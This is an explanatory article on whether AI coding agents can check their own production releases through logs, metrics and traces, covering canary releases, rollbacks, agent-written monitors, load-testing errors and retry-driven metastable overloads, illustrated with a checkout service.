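# Can AI coding agents verify their own production changes by watching logs, timings and error rates?

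## What it means for a coding agent to verify its own release

A coding agent is a language model that edits code, runs commands and uses other software tools over many steps with little human input. Programmers first used these agents mostly to write changes, which people then tested and released. Agents now often start the release too. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents trigger more than half of its roughly six million deployments a day, as the blogger paddo reports in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026). That count includes previews as well as live sites.

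In self-verification, the agent that wrote a change also checks whether it works after release, by querying records of the running system's behaviour. A person or a standing instruction prompts the check. Some companies already work this way. The alternative is independent review, in which a person, model or program that did not write the change checks it without relying on the author's account. The value of self-verification depends partly on what the running system records and partly on what people mean by "it works".

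### What a running system records

Production is the system that serves real users, and telemetry is the data that system records about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project that sets standards for such data, divides telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message, such as a note that a payment call began or failed. A metric is a total or average over a period, such as requests per second. A trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it and times each step, so an engineer can find which step made a request slow.

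Almost every release involves two metrics, error rate and p99 latency. The error rate is the share of requests that the system itself records as failed, so a request that returns a wrong answer with a success code counts as a success. The p99 latency is the response time that 99% of requests stay under. Engineers prefer it to an average because an average can look healthy while one customer in a hundred waits ten seconds. Both metrics change with load, the rate and mix of requests that a system has to serve, so a figure from a quiet night is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a busy Saturday.

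According to OpenTelemetry, the application's own code has to emit these records. If nobody wrote code to log an event, the log will not contain it.

### A checkout service

An online shop might have a checkout service that accepts orders and payments and handles 1,000 requests a second. Its error rate is 0.1%, or an average of one failed request a second. Every failure is a payment call that times out, meaning the service asks a payment provider to charge a card and gets no answer within the time it allows.

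An agent is asked to reduce these failures, so it changes the code to retry a failed payment call up to twice, for three attempts in all. This is an ordinary choice. Google's engineers set the same limit for requests that reach an overloaded server, according to O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*.

### From edit to full release

The agent first edits a working copy of the code and runs unit tests on it. A unit test checks one small, separable piece of software, such as a single function. Here it might replace the payment provider with a stand-in that fails twice and then answers, and confirm that the function makes exactly three attempts. Integration tests check several components together. Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes system tests as the next level up. These run the whole service before anyone deploys it. Some check only simple, critical behaviour. Others measure performance,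 to catch a service whose response time has risen unnoticed from 10 milliseconds to 50 and then to 100.

The agent then merges the change, adding it to the shared code from which releases are built. In many teams a second person reads the change first. After the merge, automated tools usually move the change towards production. *Implement change*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a pipeline that builds the software, runs the unit tests, installs the result in staging, runs further tests there, and deploys to production only if those succeed. Staging is a copy of the system used to test changes before they affect real users. The tests there may include a load test, which sends the copy many artificial requests to see how it behaves under heavy traffic.

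A change that gets this far may still be faulty. Google's testing chapter notes that passing tests do not prove a system is reliable, even though failing tests generally prove it is unreliable. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that some defects will reach users because test environments never match production completely and tests rarely cover every situation. Google also attributes the majority of its incidents to pushes, which are changes to running software or its configuration, so the period just after a release is the one to watch.

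To limit the damage from a bad release, engineers first give the new version a small share of live traffic. The new version is called the canary, and the old version, which runs at the same time on comparable traffic, is the control. In Google's worked example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it receives. As a canary with 5% of the traffic, it fails only 1% of all requests, compared with 20% if it were deployed everywhere at once.

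The checkout canary gets a cautious 1% of traffic, or ten requests a second, so its effects are hard to see in the figures for the whole service. If every canary request failed, the overall error rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the canary removed every timeout, the overall rate would fall to 0.099%, a change nobody would spot on a chart. The monitoring system therefore has to count the two versions separately.

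If the canary does well, its share of traffic grows in steps until the new version serves everyone. If it does badly, the team usually rolls back to the previous version. A feature flag can undo a change faster than a rollback. It is a switch that turns new code on or off for chosen users without a new release, so a team can deploy code switched off and turn it on later. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes a team that turns on a new algorithm for a random 1% of users while the rest stay on the old one. The team compares revenue and user engagement between the two groups, so it tracks more than software failures. AWS notes that if the new code causes trouble, the team can switch it off without a rollback.

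Google's testing chapter does not classify a canary as a test, because a test confirms a condition that its author specified in advance, while a canary only exposes new code to unpredictable live traffic. A canary does not always catch new faults, and whether anyone notices a fault depends on what they have chosen to monitor.

### Four jobs in one pair of hands

In self-verification, a single agent makes that choice, writes the change, reads the results and decides whether to continue. A team can assign these four jobs separately, and each can go wrong on its own.

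Before any data arrives, the agent has to choose which metrics to watch, for how long, and how large a difference counts as bad. Google advises engineers to rank metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and to keep perhaps a dozen at most, because each one needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour. The check will reject good releases if that definition is too strict and pass bad ones if it is too loose. For the checkout service, the agent might choose the error rate, the p99 latency and the number of payment timeouts in the logs. That list is sensible, but an agent that misunderstood the task when it wrote the code will probably choose checks that fit the same misunderstanding.

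Reading the results means drawing a conclusion from the numbers. The checkout canary serves 36,000 requests in an hour, and at the old error rate about 36 of them would fail. If only 25 fail, someone has to judge whether the retries prevented the other 11 failures or the drop was due to chance.

The decision to continue a release depends on the consequences of each choice as well as the evidence. Given the same numbers, a team that can roll back in a minute may reasonably do so on a weak suspicion, while a team with a deadline may prefer to wait for more data. Google's simplest rule is mechanical: pause and roll back, or call a human, if the canary's error rate is too far from the control's, and proceed if the two are similar.

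Large companies automated parts of this work well before coding agents existed, so the author of a change no longer did them. ACM Queue (2018) describes a canary analysis service at Google. A rollout tool updates a small part of production, the service compares that part with a control population, and the rollout then proceeds or is rolled back. The comparison is the same no matter who wrote the change. An engineer at Anthropic made a similar split between language models, with one agent generating the work and another evaluating it, and found that the evaluator needed explicit criteria for what counts as good before it could be reliable. In that design, a human wrote the criteria and so chose what to check.

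*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at the other end of the range, at OpenAI, whose agents write the product code, the tests and the definitions of the production dashboards, and often merge their own changes. These agents also influence the instruments that measure their work. Telemetry is still outside evidence in an important sense, because an agent's arguments cannot change whether a request timed out. But an agent that writes the logging code also decides which events are recorded.

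*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes that an agent's own report can move a piece of work only as far as "outcome ready", and that the work counts as complete only on independently observed evidence. Under this rule, the agent can still look at telemetry and report what it finds.

There is a good argument for letting the author do at least some of the checking, because the agent that wrote the retry code knows which calls it changed and which log messages to search for, while a reviewer new to the change has to work that out. But this knowledge can also lead the agent to check only the places where it already expected trouble.

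### Three things "it works" can mean

When an agent reports that a change works, it may mean that the service has not got worse, that the change does what someone asked for, or that the change is safe. Telemetry is direct evidence only for the first of these claims.

Logs, timings and error rates are well suited to checking whether a new version is worse than the old one, because they exist for both versions and an agent can compare them. Google's canary analysis service tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. According to ACM Queue, it does not try to establish that the canary is healthy in any absolute sense. If the old version has a fault and the new one keeps it, the comparison won't reveal it. The data also doesn't determine what counts as worse. If the checkout service fails less often but takes 10% longer to respond, someone has to decide whether customers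 are better off.

To verify that a change does what someone asked for, an agent needs the request, which is usually in a ticket or a conversation rather than in the telemetry. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always add black shoes to the cart when a customer clicks on them. The uptime figure wouldn't reveal this problem, so a check has to compare what was added to the cart with what the customer wanted.

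Telemetry can verify much more when the request is itself about a measurement. Lopopolo gives the example of asking an agent to ensure that a service starts in under 800 milliseconds, where the measured startup time is almost enough to tell whether the agent succeeded. The checkout change falls somewhere between the shoes and the startup time. Logs can show that failed calls now retry, and the error rate can show whether fewer requests end in a recorded failure. But the shop presumably has the broader goal of letting customers pay for their orders without trouble, and a falling error rate is only indirect evidence of that.

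Safety covers harm that may lie outside both the request and the usual metrics, such as exposed private data, damaged records or a security hole. Google's model of how much harm a canary can do covers only availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. A leak to 1% of users is still a leak, and a rollback will not retrieve the data. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter on Google's practice, gives a hypothetical example in which a push makes the software forget its access rules and allow every request, so anyone can read private content. Because requests that the service should refuse now succeed quickly, an agent that watched only the error rate and p99 latency would see nothing wrong, and might even see an improvement.

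Engineers call a fault silent when it gives wrong results while logs, timings and error rates look normal. Telemetry can help detect some of these faults if somebody chose beforehand to record the right thing, such as how often the service refuses access. In self-verification, the agent that wrote the change also chooses what to check.

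## How an agent follows its change from merge to rollback

An agent follows its change through a release in about six steps, and a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. The table lists the steps for the retry change to the checkout service.

| Step | Input | Output | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive checks | The request and the code difference | A list of metrics, log messages and limits | The list omits something the change affects, such as traffic to the payment provider |
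| Run an isolated copy | The new code and a stand-in payment provider | Telemetry from artificial requests | The stand-in is more reliable than the real provider |
| Query telemetry | Logs, metrics and traces | A finding, such as "no payment call makes more than three attempts" | The query covers the wrong version or the wrong ten minutes |
| Release to a canary | The tested build and 1% of traffic | Separate figures for canary and control | Too few requests arrive to show a difference |
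| Keep watching | A schedule or an alert, plus saved notes | New readings, or a call to a person | The session ends and nothing starts another |
| Decide | The readings and the cost of each option | A wider release, a rollback or a fix | The old version cannot run on data that the new one changed |

### Deriving checks from the code difference

A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. An agent can use it to work out which parts of the service now behave differently and what to measure there. The checkout diff shows that a payment call can now run three times, so a customer whose payment keeps timing out waits up to three times as long. The usual metrics would not show this because only about one request in 1,000 times out, and p99 latency leaves out the slowest ten in 1,000. An agent that read the diff closely would add a check on how long retried payments take.

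Ramp, which sells expense-management software, has published a detailed account of checks made this way. It first had an agent test its spreadsheet product, Ramp Sheets, every night. The agent found several real bugs a day, but it read the same files and tried the same features each time, so it missed faults that arose only in particular situations. It also struggled to find what mattered in the product's large store of telemetry. Phoenix's *Monitor Generation from Diffs* dates Ramp's article to March 2026, so newer models may do better.

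Ramp then gave its agents a narrower task. When someone merges a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), an agent reads the diff and writes monitors for the new lines. Each monitor is a standing query that raises an alert when a metric or log pattern crosses a limit. The alert starts another agent, which reproduces the fault in an isolated copy, proposes a fix and notifies the team. An engineer reviews every fix before it merges. Within a few weeks, the product went from ten hand-written monitors to more than 1,000, or one for every 75 lines of code.

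The monitors caught 40 real bugs in their first week, each within minutes of a user encountering it. In one case, a user uploaded a spreadsheet with an unusual type of embedded image, and the agent had a fix ready moments after the code failed. But routine use also triggered a great many alerts, most of them false. Ramp doesn't say how many alerts there were, so readers can't calculate what share pointed to real bugs.

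Ramp addressed this by having an agent assess each alert first, and adjust or delete the monitor if the alert was noise. This reduces false alarms, but an agent that misjudges a real alert can delete the monitor that would have caught the fault next time. Ramp advises teams to keep the monitoring they wrote themselves, because generated monitors are opaque and not yet reliable enough to use alone. Phoenix predicts that generated monitors will miss subtle rules that the code depends on.

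Datadog, whose monitoring software Ramp uses, is building this step into a product, now available as a preview. *Ship code safely at AI speed with Bits Release*, by Shiban and Turbat, describes how the system writes a validation plan for each pull request. For a bug fix, the plan checks that the original failure no longer occurs, then looks for new faults in related features. The developer can read the plan and check it for omissions. The article is Datadog's own description of its product, uses an invented furniture shop as its example, and reports no success rates.

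### Running the change in an isolated copy

Before a release, an agent can run the changed software and study its telemetry. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built a set-up for this around Codex, the company's coding agent. Each change has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code, from which Codex can start a complete instance of the application. The instance sends its logs, metrics and traces to a temporary store used only for that change.

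Codex operates the application through a browser, as a user would, and queries the store's logs with LogQL and its metrics with PromQL. The team can therefore give it measurable targets, such as the startup limit of 800 milliseconds or a two-second limit on every span, or timed step of a trace, in four important user journeys. The agent measures, edits the code, restarts the application, repeats the same actions and measures again. Lopopolo regularly sees single runs last more than six hours. When the task is complete, the system discards the copy along with its logs and metrics.

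All of this telemetry comes from a local copy that only the agent uses, not from live traffic. The checkout agent could use such a copy to repeat its unit test with the stand-in provider on the whole service and follow the retries in a trace, but it couldn't learn how often the real provider times out on a Saturday evening or how that provider handles the extra calls. Lopopolo lists what Codex can now do from a single prompt, including reproducing a bug, fixing it, recording videos of the application before and after, and, as the last step, merging the change. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that other teams would get the same results without a similar investment in their tools.

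A copy can also differ from production in unintended ways. In Shiban and Turbat's example, a new shopping assistant passes its checks in staging and then fails in production, where one service lacks permission to call another. Staging had different permissions, so no test there could have exposed the fault. The same limit applies to Amazon's DevOps Agent, which AWS describes as building and running changed software in a verification environment and generating tests for the riskiest parts of each change.

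### Moving from a canary to a full release

Once the change has merged, the agent needs a way to release it, read the result and undo it. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for companies that use its Claude models, provides release, status and rollback tools. In the worked example, Claude releases a new version of an insurer's customer portal to staging and then calls the status tool. The tool waits until five minutes after the release, then returns the percentage of requests that ended in a server error for each endpoint (an address where the service accepts requests). If the rate for any endpoint is above 1%, Claude rolls back the release. In production, a person has to authorise the release, but the rollback is approved in advance.

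That rule would catch only a badly broken release. At ten requests a second, the checkout canary receives 3,000 requests in five minutes, of which about three would fail at the old error rate. Claude would roll back only after more than 30 failures, so a release that tripled the failures from three to nine would pass. A limit based on the control's error rate could be much tighter, but the agent would then need a statistical test to separate a real difference from chance.

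Anthropic uses a more gradual method on some of its own systems, as described in *Claude on call*, an account by an engineer on its automated testing and release team. Most of the team's deployments happen behind feature flags, and the engineer built a separate agent to release them in stages. The agent manages canary traffic, looks for problems and turns a flag up or down automatically, using the engineer's own permissions. The engineer doesn't give the limits the agent applies or a record of its good and bad decisions, so the account is good evidence that Anthropic uses this method but weak evidence of how well it works.

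The length of each stage matters as well as its size. Brooker (2022) points out that a gradual release doesn't make a fault less likely. It limits the damage only if enough hours or requests pass between stages for problems to show. At Vercel, according to paddo, a release goes to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with a six-hour wait at each stage. A rollout at Amazon takes most of a week. Even a six-hour Codex run would end long before either rollout finished.

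### Watching after the session ends

A language model does nothing between inputs. After the agent reports and its session closes, another program has to restart it, and the restarted agent needs a record of what it was looking for.

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to check its change on a schedule. OpenAI's *Automations*, a guide to the Codex app, describes thread automations, which return the agent to the same conversation every few minutes, every day or every week. The agent keeps the earlier context, including its reasons for the change. The user has to specify in the prompt what to do each time, how to decide whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop. Automations that belong to a project need the app to be running and the project files to be on the computer, so shutting the computer down interrupts the checks.

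Anthropic runs its equivalent, called routines, on its own servers. A routine can start on a schedule, after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, or when another program calls it. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) lists deployment checks as an early use. The release system calls Claude after each deployment, and Claude runs quick tests on the new build, scans the error logs and posts a verdict on whether to go ahead. The check runs in a new session, so even if the same model wrote the change, it doesn't have the conversation from that work. The check also happens only once, soon after the release, so it would miss a fault that took a day to appear.

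Monitoring a release for longer catches more errors, as long as the agent can tell new errors from old ones. Suresh (2026), in *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, describes a system at LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. For 60 minutes after each release, a script collects errors and compares how often they occur with how often they occurred in the previous seven days. If an error has become unusually common, a triage agent has to connect it to a specific line of the diff before a coding agent starts on a fix. Otherwise, the coding agent might change good code in response to another company's outage. However, the triage agent sees only the latest diff, so it can't trace a fault from an earlier release that surfaces later.

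An alert lets the agent stay idle until there is something to examine. In a set-up that Anthropic recommends, a script with no language model compares a metric every hour with its average over the past 30 days. If the reading is slightly high, the script only logs it. If it is higher, the script starts Claude, with read-only access, to diagnose the cause. At three standard deviations above the average, which a steady metric would reach by chance about once a month, Claude may propose a code change or run a rollback that people approved in advance.

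Anthropic illustrates this with an invented release at 13:52 that switches off a cache, a store of recent answers, so every page view reaches an older system that can't handle the traffic. At 14:00 the hourly script finds an error rate of 1.9%, against a normal 0.2%. Claude starts the rollback at 14:02, and the old version is live again at 14:04. Recovery is quick partly because the release went out only eight minutes before the script ran. If it had gone out at 14:01, the script would not have found the fault until 15:00.

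Alert rules can also miss faults during deployments. An example rule in Anthropic's account of on-call work has Claude page the engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window. Otherwise Claude only makes a note. The exemption presumably prevents false alarms while software restarts, but new faults are most likely to appear then. A team with such a rule needs some other check during releases.

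Agents can use saved notes to pass knowledge from one session to the next. Anthropic's on-call agent records the cause and fix of each resolved incident in a file, which it reads at the start of every new investigation. One entry advises "query the data first, then theorize." It followed a mistake by the engineer, who had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before looking at the metrics. When Ramp's agents propose a fix, they add a link to it on the monitor that raised the alert, and later agents that find the link stop investigating. This prevents duplicate work, but if the fix is wrong, those agents could ignore a fault that is still affecting users.

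### Rolling back or fixing forward

When the readings are bad, a team can return to the old version or keep the new one live and release a fix, which engineers call fixing forward. A rollback is usually faster, partly because nobody has to understand the fault first. Anthropic's on-call agent takes a median of 14 minutes to post its first analysis of an incident, and a team that can roll back immediately doesn't have to wait for it. In a typical case Vercel describes for its production agent, a release at 11 p.m. breaks a checkout endpoint. The agent traces the errors to that release and recommends a rollback, and an engineer approves it. Vercel puts the time from alert to recovery at under three minutes. The agent then works on a fix while the old version serves customers.

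Suresh's system always fixes forward, so the broken version stays live while an agent writes a correction and a person reviews it. Suresh would prefer to choose between a rollback and a fix case by case. A serious rise in errors with no clear cause might call for an immediate rollback, while a well-understood bug with an obvious fix might only need a patch. Lopopolo's team puts few barriers in the way of a merge, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for a trial product with hundreds of internal users. A broken checkout loses orders for as long as it stays live, so the team responsible for it has more reason to roll back before looking for the cause.

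Automatic rollbacks are routine at some companies. Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%, according to paddo. Stripe never said how many of the 1,100 were false alarms, so the figure could reflect careful checks or oversensitive ones. A needless rollback does little harm if the next release can go out within the hour, but it does much more if it removes a security fix.

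The team also has to decide which environments to roll back. AWS suggests that after rolling back one environment, such as a single region, a team should consider rolling back others that may have the same fault, even if customers there have noticed nothing. If the fault seems specific to one environment, the team can wait for a corrected release instead.

After a rollback, someone has to check that it worked. In Anthropic's account, a colleague reported at 10 p.m. that some tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning. Claude judged the flag safe to revert, the colleague reverted it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to its baseline. Because a person noticed the fault and reversed it, the case is evidence that an agent can diagnose a problem and confirm a repair, but not that it can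 catch its own mistakes. The rollback was also very easy, since it only required switching one flag.

### Changes with no simple rollback

A rollback replaces the running code but doesn't restore records the new code deleted or recall emails it sent. Suppose the payment provider charges a customer but responds too late, so the checkout service retries and charges them again. Returning to the old version prevents further double charges, but the shop still has to find and refund the existing ones. paddo advises teams to write the code for such corrections before they need it.

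Changes to a database's structure cause a different problem, because the old code may not work with the new structure. If a release deletes a column that the old version reads, the old version will fail as soon as it is back. A feature flag doesn't help, since the code it switches back to needs the missing column too. The safer method, which paddo recommends, is to add the new structure first and remove the old one only when the team is sure it won't need to roll back.

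AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* applies similar reasoning to data formats, using the example of a service that moves from XML to JSON, two text formats for structured data. If the new version started writing JSON immediately, a rollback would leave the old version with records it couldn't read. Amazon therefore splits the change into two releases. The first lets every server read both formats while still writing XML, and the second switches the servers to writing JSON. If the second release goes wrong, the team returns to the first, which can read everything written so far. An agent has to plan this before the merge, because by the time a problem shows up in telemetry, the unreadable records already exist.

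Even a rollback that looks simple needs testing. According to a paper on DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, quoted by Willison (2022), a rollback may leave a system in a different state than it was in before the release, and teams often forget to test the procedure. DynamoDB's engineers deliberately roll the software back and run functional tests on the result. In its lesson, Anthropic similarly tells teams to rehearse rollback more than any other path in their release process, and to practise it regularly in staging.

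A company can't roll back a mobile app that customers have already installed, and correcting a web page at its source doesn't correct copies cached on other servers. paddo suggests releasing risky mobile changes behind a feature flag that is initially off. The flag has to ship with the change, because adding one later requires another release.

Vercel reports that André Balleyguier of Anthropic, speaking at a Vercel conference in 2026, proposed deciding what an agent may do alone by how reversible each action is and how far the damage could spread. The retry change is only partly reversible, because the shop can withdraw the code in minutes but has to issue a refund to reverse a payment.

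### How common the practice is

Agents now start a large share of software changes. Vercel reported in June 2026 that they trigger more than half of deployments to its infrastructure, up from less than 3% six months earlier. Vercel's earlier article *Agentic Infrastructure* put the share at over 30% and attributed three quarters of those deployments to Anthropic's Claude Code. Vercel sells hosting for agents and counts only its own customers, so its share may not be typical. On GitHub, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

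Some companies also let AI do part of the review before the merge. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes an agent at Vercel that reviews and merges most changes to one large code repository. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets AI approve 19% of its pull requests outright. But according to *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom still expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back.

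There is much less evidence about what agents do after the merge. Agents open about 70% of the pull requests in the main repository of PostHog, a product-analytics company, but PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* attributes about 4% to what the company calls its self-driving loop. Neither figure measures how often the agent that wrote a change also checks it in production.

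## What a load test in staging can and cannot show

A change that works under light traffic can fail under heavy traffic. OpenAI's isolated copies of an application serve one agent at a time, so they provide little evidence of how the software would cope with thousands of customers. To learn that before a release, an agent needs to run a load test in staging. The test can show how much traffic the new version handles and whether it slows down sooner than the old one, but if done badly, it can produce excellent response times even when the service is close to collapse.

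### Why response times rise with load

Requests take longer on a busy server mainly because they have to wait for each other. Little's law, L = λW, says that the average number of requests in progress (L) equals the number that arrive per second (λ) multiplied by the average time in seconds that each one spends in the system (W). *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) proves this for systems whose averages are finite and whose behaviour doesn't drift over time. If a checkout service receives 1,000 requests a second and each takes an average of 50 milliseconds, about 50 are in progress at any moment. If slow payment calls raise the average to two seconds, that number rises to about 2,000, even though requests arrive at the same rate. Each request in progress occupies memory and usually a network connection, and the service can run out of either.

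A second formula gives the average response time, including the wait, as R = S/(1 − ρ). Here S is the service time, the time a request takes without waiting, and ρ (rho) is the utilisation, the share of time that the server is busy. On average, a new request has L others ahead of it. It waits S for each and then takes S itself, so R = S + LS. Little's law gives L = λR, and λS is the utilisation, so R = S + ρR, which rearranges to the formula.

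With a service time of 20 ms, the average response takes 40 ms at 50% utilisation, 200 ms at 90% and 400 ms at 95%. A small inefficiency can therefore pass a light test but make a busy service much slower. If a change adds 1 ms of work to each request, the average response rises from 40 ms to 44 ms on a server at 50% utilisation. The same change pushes a server at 95% utilisation to 99.75%, and its average response climbs from 400 ms towards 8.4 seconds.

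These figures assume a single server with an unlimited queue, requests that arrive randomly and independently, and exponentially distributed service times (many short, a few long). They also assume that the server can keep up on average and has had time to settle. Most of these assumptions don't hold for real services. Several servers sharing one queue stay fast up to a higher utilisation, while more variable service times make the waits longer. The formula shows the rough shape of the curve, but an agent still has to measure the utilisation at which its own service's response times start to climb.

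### Test clients that wait for a reply

The easiest load test to write is a loop that sends a request, waits for the reply, records the time and starts again. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, call this a closed workload, because a new request starts only after an earlier one has finished. In an open workload, new requests arrive whether or not earlier ones have finished. Most of the test tools they surveyed used closed workloads, and for many tools it was hard to find out which kind they used.

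In a closed load test, each client waits for a response before sending its next request, so a test with 50 clients can never have more than 50 requests in the system. When the service slows down, the clients send requests less often and the queue stops growing, whereas real customers would keep arriving, as they do in an open test. Schroeder and colleagues tested a web server and the database of an online bookshop under open and closed workloads at the same utilisation, and the response times differed by orders of magnitude. Adding clients reduces the difference only slowly. In simulations where some requests took far longer than others, even a closed test with 1,000 clients had much lower response times than an open one.

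A closed test can understate p99 latency even more than average latency. *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse* (Brooker, 2023) simulates a server that is busy 80% of the time and usually answers in about 0.1 ms, but takes about 10 ms for one request in 1,000. The p99 is below 1 ms in a closed test with a single client, but over 25 ms with open arrivals. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, admits to a tendency to write the closed version when not thinking about the choice. An agent that has learned from engineers' code may well do the same.

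Real customers fall between the open and closed models. They arrive independently, but each sends several requests and waits for each reply before sending the next. As a rule of thumb, Schroeder and colleagues treat visits of up to five requests as open and visits of ten or more as closed. A customer paying for an order probably sends the checkout service only a few requests, so an open test is the better choice.

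Some tools make it easy to run an open load test, which starts requests at a fixed rate however long the replies take. Grafana's *Constant arrival rate* describes a setting that does this in k6, a load-testing program. k6 can keep to the rate only while it has simulated users free. By Little's law, 1,000 requests a second need about 50 users if replies take 50 ms, and 2,000 if they take two seconds. If the agent allows only 100 users, the test will become a closed one once replies average more than 100 ms, because each new request will have to wait for an earlier one to finish.

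### Requests that the test never sends

A client that waits for each reply before sending the next request also distorts the measurements. If it should send a request every second and one reply takes a minute, it skips about 59 requests, all of which would have been slow. Gil Tene, co-founder of the software company Azul Systems, named this problem coordinated omission. Tene (2013) explains in *Coordinated Omission* that losing measurements at random does little harm, but these gaps coincide with the stalls and remove mostly bad results.

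High Scalability's *Your Load Generator is Probably Lying to You*, a summary of a talk by Tene, gives an extreme example. A service answers 100 requests a second for 100 seconds, taking 1 ms for each, and then freezes for 100 seconds. Requests arriving during the freeze would have waited 50 seconds on average, so the true average over the whole test is about 25 seconds. A client that waits for each reply before sending its next request records 10,000 replies of 1 ms and one of 100 seconds. It therefore reports an average of about 11 ms and a p99 of 1 ms.

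Such figures can even make an improvement look like a regression. Suppose a fix replaces the freeze with replies that take up to 5 ms. The service is now far better, but the p99 rises from 1 ms to almost 5 ms because the test now records the requests it used to leave out. An agent told to reject any version with a worse p99 would reject the fix.

Tene's program fills in the missing measurements afterwards, using the interval at which the client should have been sending requests. Martin Thompson, an engineer who replied to Tene, pointed out that this still makes the service look better than it is, because the missing requests would also have lengthened the queue and might have brought the system down. It is safer to send every request on schedule and time it from the moment it was due. An agent can also check existing results for missing measurements. Tene notes that when they are missing,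 each long response in the log is followed by a gap before the next request.

Production telemetry can also miss delays. If a program freezes before it starts the timer for a request, the log won't include the time the request spent waiting.

### How the retry change multiplies payment calls

Even an open test with an accurate record can miss the main danger in the checkout change, which is the extra traffic it sends when payments fail. Suppose the payment provider can handle 1,667 calls a second from the shop. With one call per request, the shop's 1,000 requests a second use 60% of that capacity.

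The agent's change allows up to two retries. If a fraction f of calls fails, every request makes a first call, a fraction f makes a second, and f² makes a third, for an average of 1 + f + f² calls per request. The response times below come from the simple queue formula, with 20 ms of work for each call whether or not it succeeds.

| Share of calls that fail | Calls per request | Provider's utilisation | Average response time |
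|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 60% | 50 ms |
| 10% | 1.11 | 67% | 60 ms |
| 30% | 1.39 | 83% | 120 ms |
| 50% | 1.75 | 105% | No limit: the queue keeps growing |
| 100% | 3 | 180% | No limit: the queue keeps growing |

At the usual failure rate of 0.1%, the retries add one call per thousand. They work as the agent intended, and nothing in the telemetry looks worrying. But once about 46% of calls fail, the retries push traffic past the provider's capacity and turn a partial failure into an overload.

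A staging test with a healthy mock provider covers only the first row of the table, however many requests the agent sends. Making the mock fail half the time improves the test, but the mock also needs a limited capacity. If it can answer any number of calls at once, the extra calls from retries can't overload it, and the test will show only that the retries work.

Brooker gets a similar result with a change that seems even safer. The simulated server was only 80% busy, and clients retried after 15 ms, more than 15 times the server's p99, but the queue grew without bound. Each slow reply triggered a retry, which slowed other replies and led to more retries.

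### Overloads that outlast their cause

In the checkout example, an overload could continue long after the original fault has gone. At 50% failures, the provider receives 1,750 calls a second but can handle only 1,667, so its backlog grows by about 83 calls a second. After 40 seconds, a new call has to wait two seconds. If the checkout service times out calls after two seconds, it now records every call as failed, even when the provider eventually completes the work. It then makes three calls for each request, or 3,000 a second.

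Suppose the cause of the first failures goes away. The provider is healthy again, but it still receives 3,000 calls a second and is busy processing calls that the checkout service has already abandoned. The backlog would start to shrink only if customers' requests fell below about 556 a second, even though the provider easily handled 1,000 a second before the trouble started.

Researchers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the framework, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and feedback such as retries keeps it overloaded. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Most of the reported outages lasted hours, and one lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents,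 and engineers' errors, including faulty releases, triggered about 45%. These shares are approximate, because companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages and retries were one of the signs the researchers searched for.

The simple queue formula does not predict these failures. Without retries, a queue either drains or keeps growing, depending on whether requests arrive faster than the server can handle them. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows that retries add a third possibility, in which a queue that should drain stays full for a very long time. The researchers simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients give up after nine seconds and retry up to three times. The queue had still not emptied ten minutes after a 200-second surge to 20 requests a second. The server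 recovered quickly when the researchers cut the traffic to eight requests a second.

A server can get stuck in overload after a surge even if it normally has plenty of spare capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received five. Clients timed out after five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server was still stuck when the simulation ended, half an hour later. It recovered when the researchers shortened its queue from 150 places to 35. This is probably because a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the timeout, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so clients give up before their turn comes.

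An agent can test for this kind of failure if it designs the load test to look for it. It has to raise the traffic or the failure rate for a while, return it to normal, and keep measuring. A load test that stops when the surge ends can't show whether the service recovers.

The number of possible tests is a bigger obstacle. The result depends on the timeout, the number of retries, the length of the queue, and the size and duration of the surge. A single load test can take a day or more to set up and run. Isaacs and colleagues consider it infeasible to find these failures by testing alone. They first search with a mathematical model that takes seconds and a simulation that takes minutes, then test only the most dangerous settings on the real system. A coding agent could also write a small simulation of the checkout service, but Isaacs and colleagues warn that such results have little practical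 value until a test of the real service confirms them.

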